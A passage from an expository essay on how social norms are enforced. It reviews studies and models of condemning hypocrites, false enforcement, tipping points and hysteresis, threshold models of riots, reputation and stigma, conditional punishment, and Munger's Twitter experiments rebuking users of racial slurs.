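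The researchers used this result to explain why people dislike hypocrites, who condemn what they do themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* mentions more obvious explanations, such as a lack of self-control or the mismatch between hypocrites' words and behaviour. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argue that the deception matters more, because condemning an act falsely signals that the hypocrite doesn't commit it. In their experiments, observers judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own morality. They were much more lenient towards "honest" hypocrites, who condemned an act but admitted to committing it. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as saying that observers saw honest hypocrites as no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet.

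This dislike may also keep the signal honest. Suppose that condemning a vice improves a person's reputation by 0.3, and that an exposed hypocrite loses 2. Someone without the vice gains 0.3 by condemning it. Someone who has the vice, and a 20 per cent chance of exposure, would gain 0.3 but lose 0.4 on average, and so is better off keeping quiet.

More recent work by Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine (2023), summarized by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), found that hypocrisy about dishonesty hurt people's social standing, but admitting to a nuanced moral view hurt it more. People therefore have a reason to condemn dishonesty in absolute terms and still be dishonest now and then, which the calculation above would discourage. The finding doesn't contradict the leniency towards honest hypocrites, because they admit a failing but still uphold the rule, while a person with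 a nuanced view questions the rule itself.

### Approval from people who benefit

Dan's boss might also reward him for criticizing Ted because the criticism helps the company get more work done. The boss is then rewarding what the rebuke achieves, regardless of what it reveals about Dan. In the group of 20 from the previous section, a rebuker lost 2 and got back only 1. If each of the other 18 people who benefit shows gratitude worth 0.1 to the rebuker, the total return rises to 2.8, which is more than the rebuker loses.

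Expressing gratitude takes some effort too, so each of the 18 might leave it to the others. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, on a smaller scale. The sociologist Christine Horne looks for the solution in people's relationships. The book that contains *Metanorm Expectations* (Horne, 2009) calls its account "a relational theory of norm enforcement". On this view, people who depend on one another care how the others will react to a rebuke or to their silence. They also have a reason to thank someone who has done them a service, because they want to stay on good terms with that person anyway. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that, in Horne's experiments, an interest in how others behave can motivate people both to sanction violators and to sanction the sanctioners.

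Peer approval can also work against a norm, as it does where Colombians mock informers. Whether it supports condemnation depends on what the condemner's peers want.

### Condemning to prove sincerity

Some groups demand conviction as well as obedience. Willer and colleagues give the example of a form that University of California employees still had to sign in 2009, stating that they would defend the US constitution and that they accepted this obligation freely, "without any mental reservation". People who obey a norm without believing in it may worry that others can tell, and one way to look sincere is to condemn violators, as believers do. Willer and colleagues call this false enforcement.

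Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) used a computer simulation to study false enforcement, in which people enforce a norm they privately dislike. The simulation was based on a game called the emperor's dilemma, after the Hans Christian Andersen story in which everyone praises an emperor's nonexistent clothes for fear of looking stupid. Each player decides whether to obey an unpopular norm and whether to enforce it. All players would prefer that everybody ignore the norm, but those who expect everyone else to obey and enforce it do best by doing the same. In the simulation, a very small group of true believers could start a cascade of obedience and false enforcement that quickly took over a vulnerable population.

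Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of people believe in a norm and condemn anyone who breaks it. The other 90 per cent dislike the norm, and their losses from obeying it are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A violator loses 1 if everybody condemns the violation and proportionally less if fewer people do. At first a violator loses only 0.1, so the only unbelievers who obey are those who would lose less than that by obeying, about 11 per cent of the population. If they obey silently, the process stops there, with 21 per cent obeying. If they also condemn violators to look sincere, a violator loses 0.21, and more people obey and condemn. The share of people doing both rises from 10 per cent to 21, 34, 48, 64 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone, including the 90 per cent who dislike the norm.

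Because the penalties are real, such a norm is harder to dislodge than one that rests only on a mistake about what others think. In Andersen's story, a child laughs at the naked emperor and the pretense ends. Under the payoffs in the calculation, the adults would scold the child, and anyone who joined in the laughter would lose 1.

When Centola and colleagues also let enforcers come to believe in what they were enforcing, the norm collapsed. This is probably because sincere believers condemn people to change their behaviour, so they have little reason to continue once everyone obeys, but people who are trying to look sincere need to keep condemning. If most of them become believers, the pressure on the remaining unbelievers disappears.

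Willer and colleagues tested whether real people behave like this. They asked 52 students to rate three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups came from the same bottle, and the third contained added vinegar. Each student first saw the ratings of four other participants, all simulated by a computer. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other below the vinegary one. A fifth simulated participant then rated the identical wines equally. Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 went along with the group and rated the praised wine above the identical one.

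The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine. Those who had gone along with the group gave the lone dissenter lower grades than the others in public, but higher grades in private. Students who had rated the wines for themselves gave the dissenter higher grades in both settings. The groups were small, since the 27 conformists were divided between public and private grading.

A second study, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the experimenters attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Those who first saw four other participants praise it gave it an average of 2.73. Students who praised the essay gave higher grades to others who had praised it than to the dissenter when the grades they gave were public, but graded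 both about equally in private.

False enforcement helps the enforcer only if it fools some people. In a third study, 45 students guessed the private opinion of someone who had publicly praised the essay. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 among students told that this person had given a critic of the essay a low grade, and 6.31 among those told that the person had graded everyone equally.

The students gave up nothing by condemning a dissenter. Willer and colleagues expect that false enforcement would be rarer, but more convincing, if it required a sacrifice. The group's opinion also had to be believable for students to go along with it. In a pilot study, the simulated participants praised the vinegary wine, and the real ones disagreed.

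### When condemnation arouses suspicion

Condemning others does not always make a person look sincere. During China's Cultural Revolution, students accused officials and one another of secretly opposing Mao, and the accusations raised suspicions about the accusers. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, argue that condemnation looks sincere or suspicious depending on whether anyone asked for the condemner's opinion. The students in Willer's studies had to grade their peers, so refusing to criticize the dissenter would have looked like agreement. In most situations a bystander can say nothing and later claim not to have noticed the violation, so observers may wonder why someone chose to speak.

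They tested this with 1,083 online participants, who read about six new students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. Five said it should not. The sixth had favoured a ban in an anonymous questionnaire that everyone saw by accident. An administrator then revealed that one of the other five had also privately favoured a ban. In some versions, the known dissenter claimed to be quite sure who it was, so the secret supporter had reason to fear exposure. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely a particular student was to be the secret supporter.

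| What that student did | With the threat of exposure | Without the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Criticized the dissenter when asked | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| Declined to criticize the dissenter when asked | 6.74 | 6.32 |
| Criticized the dissenter without anyone asking | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| Stayed silent when nobody was asked | 4.77 | 5.47 |

When asked for an opinion, a student who criticized the dissenter looked more sincere than one who didn't. Unprompted criticism aroused suspicion when students who secretly agreed with the dissenter had reason to fear exposure, but not otherwise. A party colleague is therefore safer answering a journalist's question about the politician's insult than calling a press conference about it, at least if voters suspect that others in the party have made similar jokes.

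Kim and Zuckerman Sivan infer that people may condemn too little, because those who speak up risk drawing suspicion. But their participants only read about condemnation, so the experiments don't show whether real witnesses hold back for this reason. The results still limit the signalling theory, because Jordan's Signallers were in a game that offered them the choice to punish, and nobody had reason to suspect them of hiding anything.

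### Why witnesses punish kinds of act but not degrees

Whether condemning is worthwhile may depend on how many others a witness expects to join in. Someone who criticizes a powerful politician alone may lose a career, but ten people who do it together may be safe. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) uses this dependence on others to explain why governments object to a regime that uses chemical weapons but often tolerate one that kills far more people by other means.

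In one model, two witnesses each decide whether to sanction a violator. In one version, each gets 4 if both sanction or if neither does. A witness who sanctions alone gets 0, and one who holds back while the other sanctions gets 2. A witness therefore does better by sanctioning only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other will sanction too.

Suppose two governments intend to sanction any regime that has killed more than 1 per cent of its civilians. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the share killed, and neither can check the other's. A government whose estimate is exactly 1 per cent thinks there is an even chance that the other's is higher. Its average payoff would be 2 if it sanctioned and 3 if it held back, so it holds back. A government whose estimate is just above 1 per cent does the same, because the odds are still close to even.

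In practice the limit is now a little higher, perhaps 1.1 per cent. But a government whose estimate is 1.1 per cent then faces the same problem, so the limit keeps rising until neither government sanctions anyone. If sanctioning alone were less risky, so that a government would sanction even when it was less than half sure the other would join it, the limit would fall instead until both sanctioned every regime.

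A rule against chemical weapons doesn't unravel like this. Suppose that a fifth of regimes use them and that two governments each run a test for residue that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A government that finds residue is 79 per cent sure that the other found it too. That is above the two-thirds it needs, so it sanctions. A government that finds none thinks there is about a 6 per cent chance that the other found some, so it holds back. Whatever the test shows, neither government is close to indifferent between sanctioning and holding back.

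Hoffman and colleagues show that a limit can survive if harm comes in a few levels, but it becomes more fragile as the number of levels grows. In one version with 10 levels, a limit survives if the certainty a witness needs is between one-third and two-thirds. With 20 levels and the same relative error, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent. A limit also survives if everyone sees the same measurement. For example, students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when a large public thermometer shows at least 95 degrees Fahrenheit.

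People who act alone can also judge by degree. Someone choosing a partner can reject anyone who seems too selfish, without worrying about where others draw the line. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect people to distrust a violator in proportion to the harm done, but to feel outrage based on the kind of act. Charlotte, who is only choosing a colleague for a project, can consider how much time Ted wastes, whereas colleagues who want to confront him together may need a simple rule against using Facebook at work. Similarly, members of a party can more easily agree that an opponent's family is off-limits than agree on how hurtful an insult must be before they condemn it.

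One objection is that categories are easier to notice and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays a part but doubt that it explains cases where well-informed people deliberate over high stakes. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers, for example, argued that chemical weapons would be more effective or humane than conventional ones at Iwo Jima. The paper supports its theory with illustrations like this rather than tests on people. It also assumes that witnesses want to act together, which would need its own explanation, such as a fear of retaliation or of punishment for holding back.

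Commentators criticized Barack Obama for considering military action over the Syrian government's chemical weapons after doing little while that government killed roughly 100,000 civilians. Hoffman and colleagues use the model to defend him, arguing that governments can sustain a norm against chemical weapons more easily than one against killing civilians, and that the chemical weapons norm prevents at least some deaths.

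### The same rewards for harmful norms

None of these rewards depends on whether the norm does any good. The trustworthy and exploitative Signallers in the example could be loyal and half-hearted members of a persecuting movement. If members want loyal partners, and loyal people find it easier to condemn dissenters, then members have a reason to condemn under the same numbers. Peers can also be as grateful to someone who enforces a cruel custom as to someone who stops a thief.

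Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, shows how this can happen with opinions. People in the model want others to think well of their values but also to say what they think, and listeners have to guess whether an unpopular opinion comes from bad values or from different beliefs about the facts. Golman applies this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American who opposed the war might have been unpatriotic or might have doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If many patriotic doubters speak up, listeners can't conclude much from one person's opposition, so speaking up does little harm to a person's reputation. If most doubters keep quiet, the few who speak look unpatriotic, which gives the others a reason to stay silent. Either pattern can sustain itself, whether or not Iraq had the weapons.

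Golman also finds that people feel less pressure to express the approved opinion when more of them have the approved values. If nearly everyone is patriotic, an opponent of the war is probably a patriot with doubts. The pressure is greatest where people suspect that many of their neighbours lack the approved values. Similarly, in Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's experiments, the threat of exposure made participants suspicious of volunteers.

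Categories can make a harmful norm easier to enforce. Under Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, a norm required black people to give up their seats to white people. The "one drop" rule counted anyone with any African ancestry as black, so the norm depended on a category rather than on how dark someone's skin was. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this category let white Southerners coordinate their sanctions, which differences in shade would not have done. They think the same logic explains why norms against discriminating by race or sex are now strong, while norms against discriminating by height, weight or looks are weaker.

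## How strong must disapproval be, and does a norm fail suddenly or by degrees?

A norm survives only if people expect to lose at least as much as they gain by breaking it. In the running example, breaking the norm brings a benefit of 1 and guilt reduces it by 0.3, so when everyone complies, sanctions must reduce it by at least another 0.7. Suppose that s, the strength of sanctions, starts at 1 and falls a little every year, perhaps because people move house more often and care less what their neighbours think. At 0.9 and 0.8 everyone still complies, and an observer who looked only at behaviour would see no change. Meanwhile the tipping point, 0.7/s, rises from 70 per cent to 78 and then 88 per cent, so a smaller lapse in compliance would make the norm collapse. Once s drops below 0.7, people do better by violating the norm even when everyone else complies, and compliance falls from 100 per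 cent to zero. Eliaz and Spiegler's model of whataboutism has a comparable threshold in the sensitivity of the setting.

Raising s again does not bring compliance back. A violator loses 0.3 + s·x, and x is now zero, so the sanction s·x is zero however large s is. To restore the norm, enough people would have to start complying at the same time to pass the tipping point. A larger s lowers the share needed, from 70 per cent of people at s = 1 to 35 per cent at s = 2 and 10 per cent at s = 7.

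A norm may need much stronger disapproval to recover than it needed to survive. In the variant where 10 per cent of people comply out of guilt alone and another 10 per cent have a temptation of 1.5, a norm with 90 per cent compliance holds until s falls to about 0.78. After it collapses, only the 10 per cent who comply out of guilt are left to sanction anyone, and the majority return to the norm only if s reaches 7. At any strength between 0.78 and 7, the same people may keep the norm or ignore it depending on what they did before, a dependence on history that physicists call hysteresis.

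A penalty that doesn't depend on other people's compliance avoids the problem. A reliable fine of 0.7 makes everyone in the basic example comply, even in a lawless population. If s is still 1, the authorities can then abolish the fine, because social sanctions are now enough to sustain compliance.

### When one person makes the difference

In the basic example everyone has the same temptation, so everyone stops complying at the same point. When people differ, a norm can break down one person at a time. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1. Those two set off the next, and soon all 100 are rioting.

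If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, although the two crowds differ by one person.

The running example produces thresholds like these if temptations are spread evenly from just over 1.3 down to just over 0.3. The crowd with the gap then has one violator and 99 people who comply. If the strength of sanctions, s, falls by 2 per cent, from 1 to 0.98, the two people with a threshold of 2 need only one violator before they violate too, and everybody else follows in turn until all 100 are violating.

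Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25 and little variation, hardly anybody is willing to start, and the riot stays small. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. Up to that value, the response curve for rioting crosses the diagonal near the bottom, and the riot stops growing at the crossing. Beyond it, the curve stays above the diagonal in that region, and the riot grows until almost everyone has joined.

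Chance has a large effect in such cases. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with the evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent contain no instigator. Another 14 per cent contain exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, though the same city could also produce a riot of 100.

Granovetter's rioters follow their thresholds exactly, so any gap in the thresholds stops a riot from spreading. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They drew random crowds of 100 from the bell curve at its critical point. Without errors, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot stalled in the rest. With errors, everyone rioted in every crowd within about 25 rounds, because somebody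 eventually joined before their threshold was met, which carried the riot past the gap. Outcomes in groups of ten stayed hard to predict. A gap in the thresholds may therefore protect a norm in a committee, but a large population is likely to get past it.

### Customs that outlast belief in them

People's attitudes in these models stay fixed while their behaviour changes. In *A theory of social custom, of which unemployment may be one consequence* (1980), the economist George Akerlof let attitudes erode too. His introduction describes a spiral in which a few people with unusual tastes break a custom for the money, even if everyone believes in it. Their disobedience weakens the belief, which leads to more disobedience, and in the long run the custom disappears. Many unprofitable customs persist, however, and Akerlof suggests this is because people who disobey them lose reputation.

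Let b be the share of people who believe in the custom. In the letters of the running example, believers suffer guilt and a loss of reputation when they disobey, while unbelievers lose only reputation:

- A believer obeys if t ≤ h + s·b.
- An unbeliever obeys if t ≤ s·b.

Belief then follows behaviour, since parents are less likely to hand down a custom that many people flout. A simple way to write this is

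next generation's b = b + β(x − b),

where x is the share who obey and β, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. Suppose that β = 1, so that each generation's belief equals the previous generation's obedience. Suppose also that t is 1 and h is 0.3, except that 5 per cent of people, whatever their beliefs, face a temptation too great to resist.

With s = 1, everyone believes at the start and 95 per cent obey. In the next generation 95 per cent believe, and an unbeliever would lose only 0.95 by disobeying, so unbelievers disobey and obedience falls to 90 per cent. Over the next five generations it falls to 86, 81, 77, 74 and 70 per cent. In the eighth generation slightly under 70 per cent believe, so even believers would lose slightly less than 1 by disobeying, and obedience drops from 70 per cent to zero.

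With s = 1.1, an unbeliever in the second generation would lose 1.045 by disobeying, and so obeys. Obedience and belief both stay at 95 per cent, and the custom lasts indefinitely, kept up partly by people who don't believe in it. The other lasting outcome is that nobody believes or obeys. If a shock pushed belief below 91 per cent, unbelievers would stop obeying and the erosion would start again.

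Akerlof used the theory to explain unemployment. An employer could often save money by hiring unemployed people at less than the going wage. But according to Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, existing employees won't train newcomers who undercut them, because they would lose their reputation by taking part in the violation. Wages then stay at a level people consider fair, and some people who would work for less can't find a job.

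### Honour and stigma

The reputational loss in Akerlof's theory grows with the number of believers by assumption. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, derive the loss from what observers infer about a person. People differ in their public spirit, v, which others can't see. Complying costs c, and y is any reward for complying or fine for not complying. Observers know only who complied, so they credit each person who did with the average public spirit of those who comply, H, and everyone else with the average of those who don't, S. Honour depends on H and stigma on S. If m is how much people care about their image, and the effect of the act on others is held fixed, a person complies when

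v + y + m(H − S) ≥ c.

Someone whose public spirit equals the cutoff v* = c − y − m(H − S) is indifferent between complying and not, and everyone above it complies. The averages H and S both depend on the cutoff. As compliance spreads, the people who join are less public-spirited than those already complying, so honour falls. The remaining holdouts are also less public-spirited on average, so stigma grows. The pressure to comply rises only if stigma grows by more than honour falls.

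Suppose that public spirit runs from 0 to 4, and that 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 per cent of people have each level.

| Share who comply | Average public spirit of those who comply | Average public spirit of those who don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.00 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| 25% | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 0.00 | 2.11 |

Reputational pressure is strongest when nearly everyone complies or hardly anyone does, and weakest in between, where complying or not reveals little about a person. Bénabou and Tirole show that this pattern holds whenever most people are moderately motivated to comply and few are at either extreme. Compliance therefore reinforces itself where it is already common. They call behaviour of this kind respectable, and one of their examples is not mistreating one's family. Donating a kidney to a stranger is instead admirable, and each donor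 would gain less honour if more people did it. The term s·x in the running example fits respectable behaviour but has the wrong sign for admirable behaviour.

If complying costs 3, there is no reward or fine, and m is 1, compliance can remain at either 95 or 75 per cent. At 95 per cent, people with a public spirit of 1 get 1 + 2.11 = 3.11 from complying, which is more than it costs them. At 75 per cent, they would get only 2.60, so they don't comply, while people with a public spirit of 2 get 3.60 and do. If the norm fails in this population, compliance therefore falls only from 95 to 75 per cent.

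Two lasting outcomes are harder to get when public spirit varies smoothly. As the cutoff falls, the next person to be persuaded cares less about the public good, so m(H − S) has to rise by more than v* falls. That requires people to care a great deal about their image, and Bénabou and Tirole assume for most of the paper that this concern is weaker than that. Reputation then multiplies the effect of a fine. If each one-point fall in the cutoff raises the pressure by half a point, a fine that would lower the cutoff by one point on its own lowers it by two.

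A multiplier of this kind slows a norm's recovery but doesn't prevent it. From 1990 to 1993, local councils in Britain levied a deeply unpopular poll tax in place of a property-based tax. According to Bénabou and Tirole's summary, a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson found that evasion rose from about 3 per cent to about 15 per cent. It fell only gradually after the old kind of tax returned, and was still above its original level in 2009. Councils where evasion had risen most remained the least compliant throughout. In the running example the norm would never have recovered without a further push, so British taxpayers seem to fit the milder case, in which the effects of a shock last a long time but eventually fade.

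Bénabou and Tirole also give a reason to be cautious about using a fine to rescue a norm. A government often knows more than its citizens about how many people cheat, so citizens may take a tough new penalty as a sign that cheating is common. In an experiment they cite, by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, pairs of players chose how much effort to put into a shared task. Penalties imposed by the experimenters raised effort. But when a third party who had seen the previous round imposed the penalties, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less.

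### Which feedback makes a collapse sudden?

The physicist Nuno Crokidakis compares two kinds of feedback directly. In the reinforcing kind, each violation makes the next one more attractive. In the stabilizing kind, each makes the next one less attractive. Crokidakis (2026), in *The propensity for disobedience*, lets d be the share of people who break a rule, so d is 1 − x. A rule-breaker gains 1 and saves 0.2 in effort, and pays a fine of 5 with probability p. In the reinforcing version, social sanctions and the lost rewards of a good reputation add up to 0.9 when everyone else complies and shrink in proportion as compliance falls. The net gain from breaking the rule is then

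1.2 − 5p − 0.9(1 − d).

Rule-breaking spreads when its net payoff is positive and shrinks when it is negative. If everyone complies, compliance lasts as long as the chance of a fine is above 6 per cent. If nobody complies, only the fine deters rule-breaking, and the chance has to exceed 24 per cent before compliance returns. At 15 per cent the tipping point is one half, so a population moves to full compliance if more than half comply at the start and to none if fewer than half do.

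In the stabilizing version, the reward for a good reputation is a constant 0.6, and rule-breakers lose up to 0.2 as rule-breaking spreads. Crokidakis gives the example of traffic violations, which benefit drivers less when so many people commit them that the roads clog up. The net gain is 0.6 − 5p − 0.2d, and the population settles where it equals zero.

| Chance of a fine | Rule-breakers, reinforcing feedback | Rule-breakers, stabilizing feedback |
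|---|---|---|
| 12% | None or all, depending on the past | 0% |
| 11% | None or all, depending on the past | 25% |
| 10% | None or all, depending on the past | 50% |
| 9% | None or all, depending on the past | 75% |
| 8% | None or all, depending on the past | 100% |
| 5% | All | 100% |

With stabilizing feedback, a small change in enforcement has a proportionate effect, and reversing the change reverses the effect. Compliance changes gradually only in the sense that it doesn't jump. With these numbers, it still falls from full to none when enforcement drops by four percentage points.

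Real settings can have both kinds of feedback. If rule-breakers in the reinforcing version also lose αd, the net gain becomes 0.3 − 5p + (0.9 − α)d. This gain grows with d only if α is less than 0.9, so collapse is sudden only in that case.

The people in Crokidakis's model are also all alike, and differences between people can make a decline gradual even when the feedback is reinforcing. In the running example, let temptations be spread evenly between 0 and 1.25 and leave guilt at 0.3. Everyone complies as long as s is at least 0.95. Compliance is 86 per cent at 0.9, 67 per cent at 0.8, and 55 per cent at 0.7, where the norm collapsed among identical people. The slope of the response curve, s/1.25, is below 1 at these values, so the curve crosses the diagonal only once. Sudden collapse therefore requires both reinforcing feedback and people similar enough that many of them stop complying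 at about the same point.

In field experiments, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg found that visible graffiti or litter made passers-by more likely to break other rules, but violations did not become universal. Crokidakis reads this limited increase as a sign of stabilizing feedback, although reinforcing feedback among people who differ widely would produce the same result.

### Do people punish less when violations are common?

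Reinforcing feedback requires that violators lose less as violations spread. They lose less partly because fewer people are left to condemn them. Those who remain may also condemn less harshly, a possibility Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) tested in *Conditional punishment*.

In one experiment, 999 participants were paired to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 25 and left the other with 9. Defecting therefore always earned a player 7 points more than cooperating. Players could then spend up to 10 points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point spent took 3 from the partner. In one version, participants stated how much they would punish for each possible level of cooperation in a group of earlier players. That group had no effect on anyone's earnings, so neither a selfish player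 nor someone who simply thought defection wrong had a reason to take it into account.

Even so, many participants punished more when cooperation was more common. The researchers call them norm enforcers, and they were one of the largest groups among the 64 per cent who ever punished. When fewer than 5 per cent of the earlier players had cooperated, norm enforcers paid an average of 1.6 points to punish a defector. When more than 95 per cent had, they paid 6.3. Their punishment would take about 5 points from a defector in the first case, less than the 7 gained by defecting, and about 19 in the second. Others punished equally hard whatever the earlier players had done, and a smaller group punished less as cooperation became more common. On average, punishment increased with cooperation.

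Norm enforcers punished about a quarter as hard when cooperation was rare as when it was nearly universal. If everyone in the basic example behaved like this, with severity rising evenly as cooperation became more common, a violator would lose 0.3 + x(0.25 + 0.75x), and the tipping point would move from 70 per cent to about 81 per cent. The norm would then survive far fewer violations than the share of people upholding it suggests. The true shift is probably smaller, because some participants punished violators however common cooperation was.

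In another version of the experiment, participants could base their punishment on how much the earlier players had punished. Many imitated them, paying 0.8 points to punish when the earlier players had paid nothing and 6.5 when they had paid the maximum. From simulations based on these results, Li and colleagues conclude that imitators help cooperation get started, while norm enforcers, who punish less when cooperation is rare, are better at keeping it going.

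People may also fall silent because they misread one another. In *Declining Moral Standards and the Role of Law*, Mialon assumes that people find it harder to condemn someone when they expect less support from others. Suppose a witness who condemns alone loses 1, this loss shrinks in proportion to the share of neighbours who agree, and the discomfort of keeping quiet equals a loss of 0.4. The witness then speaks only if they expect more than 60 per cent of the neighbours to agree. The witness can see only what the neighbours do, so if the neighbours are quiet for the same reason, the witness will underestimate how much they disapprove. Standards can then decline even though most people hold strong moral values. Mialon argues that legal penalties slow the decline because they set a minimum punishment that doesn't depend on guesses about what the neighbours think.

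The physicist Krzysztof Kułakowski had already built a fading willingness to punish into a model. Kułakowski (2008), in *Cops or robbers*, divides people into violators, punishers and those who obey without punishing. The obedient turn into violators out of temptation and into punishers out of anger at violations, but their anger weakens as violators become more numerous, which Kułakowski likens to exhaustion. Punishers give up at a rate that depends on c, the burden of punishing. If φ is the deterrent effect of punishment divided by temptation, the share of violators settles at

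½(1 − √(1 − 4c/φ)).

With φ = 4, the share of violators is 10 per cent when c is 0.36, 20 per cent at 0.64, 30 per cent at 0.84 and 40 per cent at 0.96. It reaches one half at c = 1, and above that everyone becomes a violator. Making punishment easier again doesn't reverse this, because universal violation is always stable. A norm can thus weaken visibly for some time and still fail suddenly. Kułakowski suggests an amnesty that would let former violators condemn others, since in the model there is otherwise nobody left to do it.

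### When witnesses accept an excuse

People may punish less when violations are common because they find common violations easier to forgive. Courts often judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. In *Anger and Enforcement*, Robert Akerlof (2016) proposes that ordinary witnesses use the same test. In his model, a witness who believes people have a duty to follow a rule gets angry at a violation only if a person with a sense of duty would have complied.

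In the letters of the running example, there are three cases, depending on the temptation:

- If t is at most h, a dutiful person complies even without punishment, so violations always anger the witness.
- If t is greater than h + s, no punishment the witness can impose would make a dutiful person comply, so the witness excuses the violation.
- If t lies in between, either outcome can last. Where dutiful people comply, violations provoke anger, and fear of that anger keeps dutiful people compliant. Where they don't comply, witnesses excuse violations, and dutiful people have no reason to start complying.

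The basic example, with t = 1, h = 0.3 and s = 1, is in the intermediate range. Robert Akerlof uses this range to explain corruption traps, in which officials take bribes because honest people in their position would do the same, and the public tolerates it for the same reason. Witnesses still have the courage to condemn bribery and still think officials have a duty not to take bribes, but they no longer blame any particular official.

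Survey answers fit the idea that hardship counts as an excuse. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that 68 per cent of respondents excused a company for cutting wages when it was losing money, and 75 per cent excused a landlord for raising the rent when costs had gone up, even though the increase would force the tenant to move.

Witnesses often can't tell whether a violator had a good excuse, so the violator's record matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of people are dutiful and comply unless circumstances make it too hard, which happens a fifth of the time, and that the other 10 per cent have no sense of duty and never comply. After one violation, the chance that the violator has no sense of duty is 36 per cent. After two it is 74 per cent, and after three it is 93 per cent. It therefore makes sense to respond mildly to a first offence and more harshly to later ones, even without any plan to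 deter. A single violation also looks worse where fewer people are dutiful, because the violator is less likely to have an excuse. This stabilizing feedback works against the trap.

If witnesses see no duty to obey a rule, they excuse every violation, and increasing their power to punish changes nothing. Official punishment can even backfire when people regard it as illegitimate. Robert Akerlof cites Daniel Chen's study of soldiers whom the British army sentenced to death during the First World War. Executing British deserters reduced absences, but executing Irish soldiers, or men convicted of offences other than desertion, increased them.

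Under the reasonable person test, a politician who mocks an opponent's husband has no excuse if politicians rarely make such jokes. But if decent politicians in every party make them under campaign pressure, the offender can point to them as a defense, and a colleague who disapproves may still let the remark pass.

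## Whose criticism hurts, and does "what about your side?" work as a defence?

A politician criticised for mocking an opponent's husband has a stronger defence if they can cite similar jokes from the critic's own party that nobody there objected to. In their model of whataboutism, Eliaz and Spiegler assume that internal condemnation, a rebuke from the offender's own camp, always hurts the offender. They also assume that external condemnation, a rebuke from the rival camp, hurts just as much unless the offender can cite a comparable offence that the rival camp let pass. Several experiments bear on these assumptions, though few were designed to test them.

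### Rebuking strangers on Twitter

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, rebuked Twitter users who had harassed others with a slur against black people, and varied who seemed to deliver the rebuke. In August and September 2015, Munger searched for people who had sent the slur directly to another user, keeping those whose tweets regularly contained offensive words and leaving out minors and friends who appeared to be joking with each other. Of the 242 users selected, 158 gave neither a name nor a photograph, and the rest were white men. Within a day of the offending tweet, 191 users received a reply reminding them that such language hurts real people. The other 51 received no reply and served as a comparison group.

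The replies came from accounts that Munger controlled. Each showed the same cartoon man in professional clothes, with light or dark skin and a name to match. Some accounts had at most 10 followers. Others had 500 to 550 followers, which Munger had bought to make the accounts look influential.

Only the white accounts with many followers made a statistically significant difference. In the first week, the 50 users they rebuked cut their use of the slur by 0.26 uses a day more than the comparison group did. The difference was 0.16 over the first two weeks and 0.11 over the first month, or about 186 fewer uses in all. After two months, Munger could no longer detect an effect.

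The white accounts with few followers had no significant effect, which counts against the assumption that internal condemnation always hurts the offender. Status seems to matter as well, whereas the model gives every member of a camp the same weight. The reduction in slur use appeared only among the 158 anonymous users. Among the other 84, no kind of critic reduced it, and those rebuked by a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week. Munger had expected identifiable users to care more about a rebuke.

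With about 50 users for each kind of critic, the experiment could not measure the differences between critics precisely. Dropout rates also differed, with nine of the 50 users in the successful group tweeting fewer than 25 times afterwards, compared with two of the 48 rebuked by black accounts with many followers. Munger counted users whose later tweets were missing as having stopped using the slur, which makes the rebuke look more effective in the group with more dropouts. When Munger assumed instead that they had carried on as before, the estimates shrank slightly but the pattern remained.

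In a second experiment, reported in *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2020) rebuked partisans who were being uncivil during the 2016 presidential election. All the critics claimed to share the politics of the people they rebuked, according to Munger's summary, *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter*, so the experiment did not compare insiders with outsiders. It did show that criticism from insiders is not all equally effective. *Don't @ Me* reports that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one in the first week, although no message had a significant effect on the first day.

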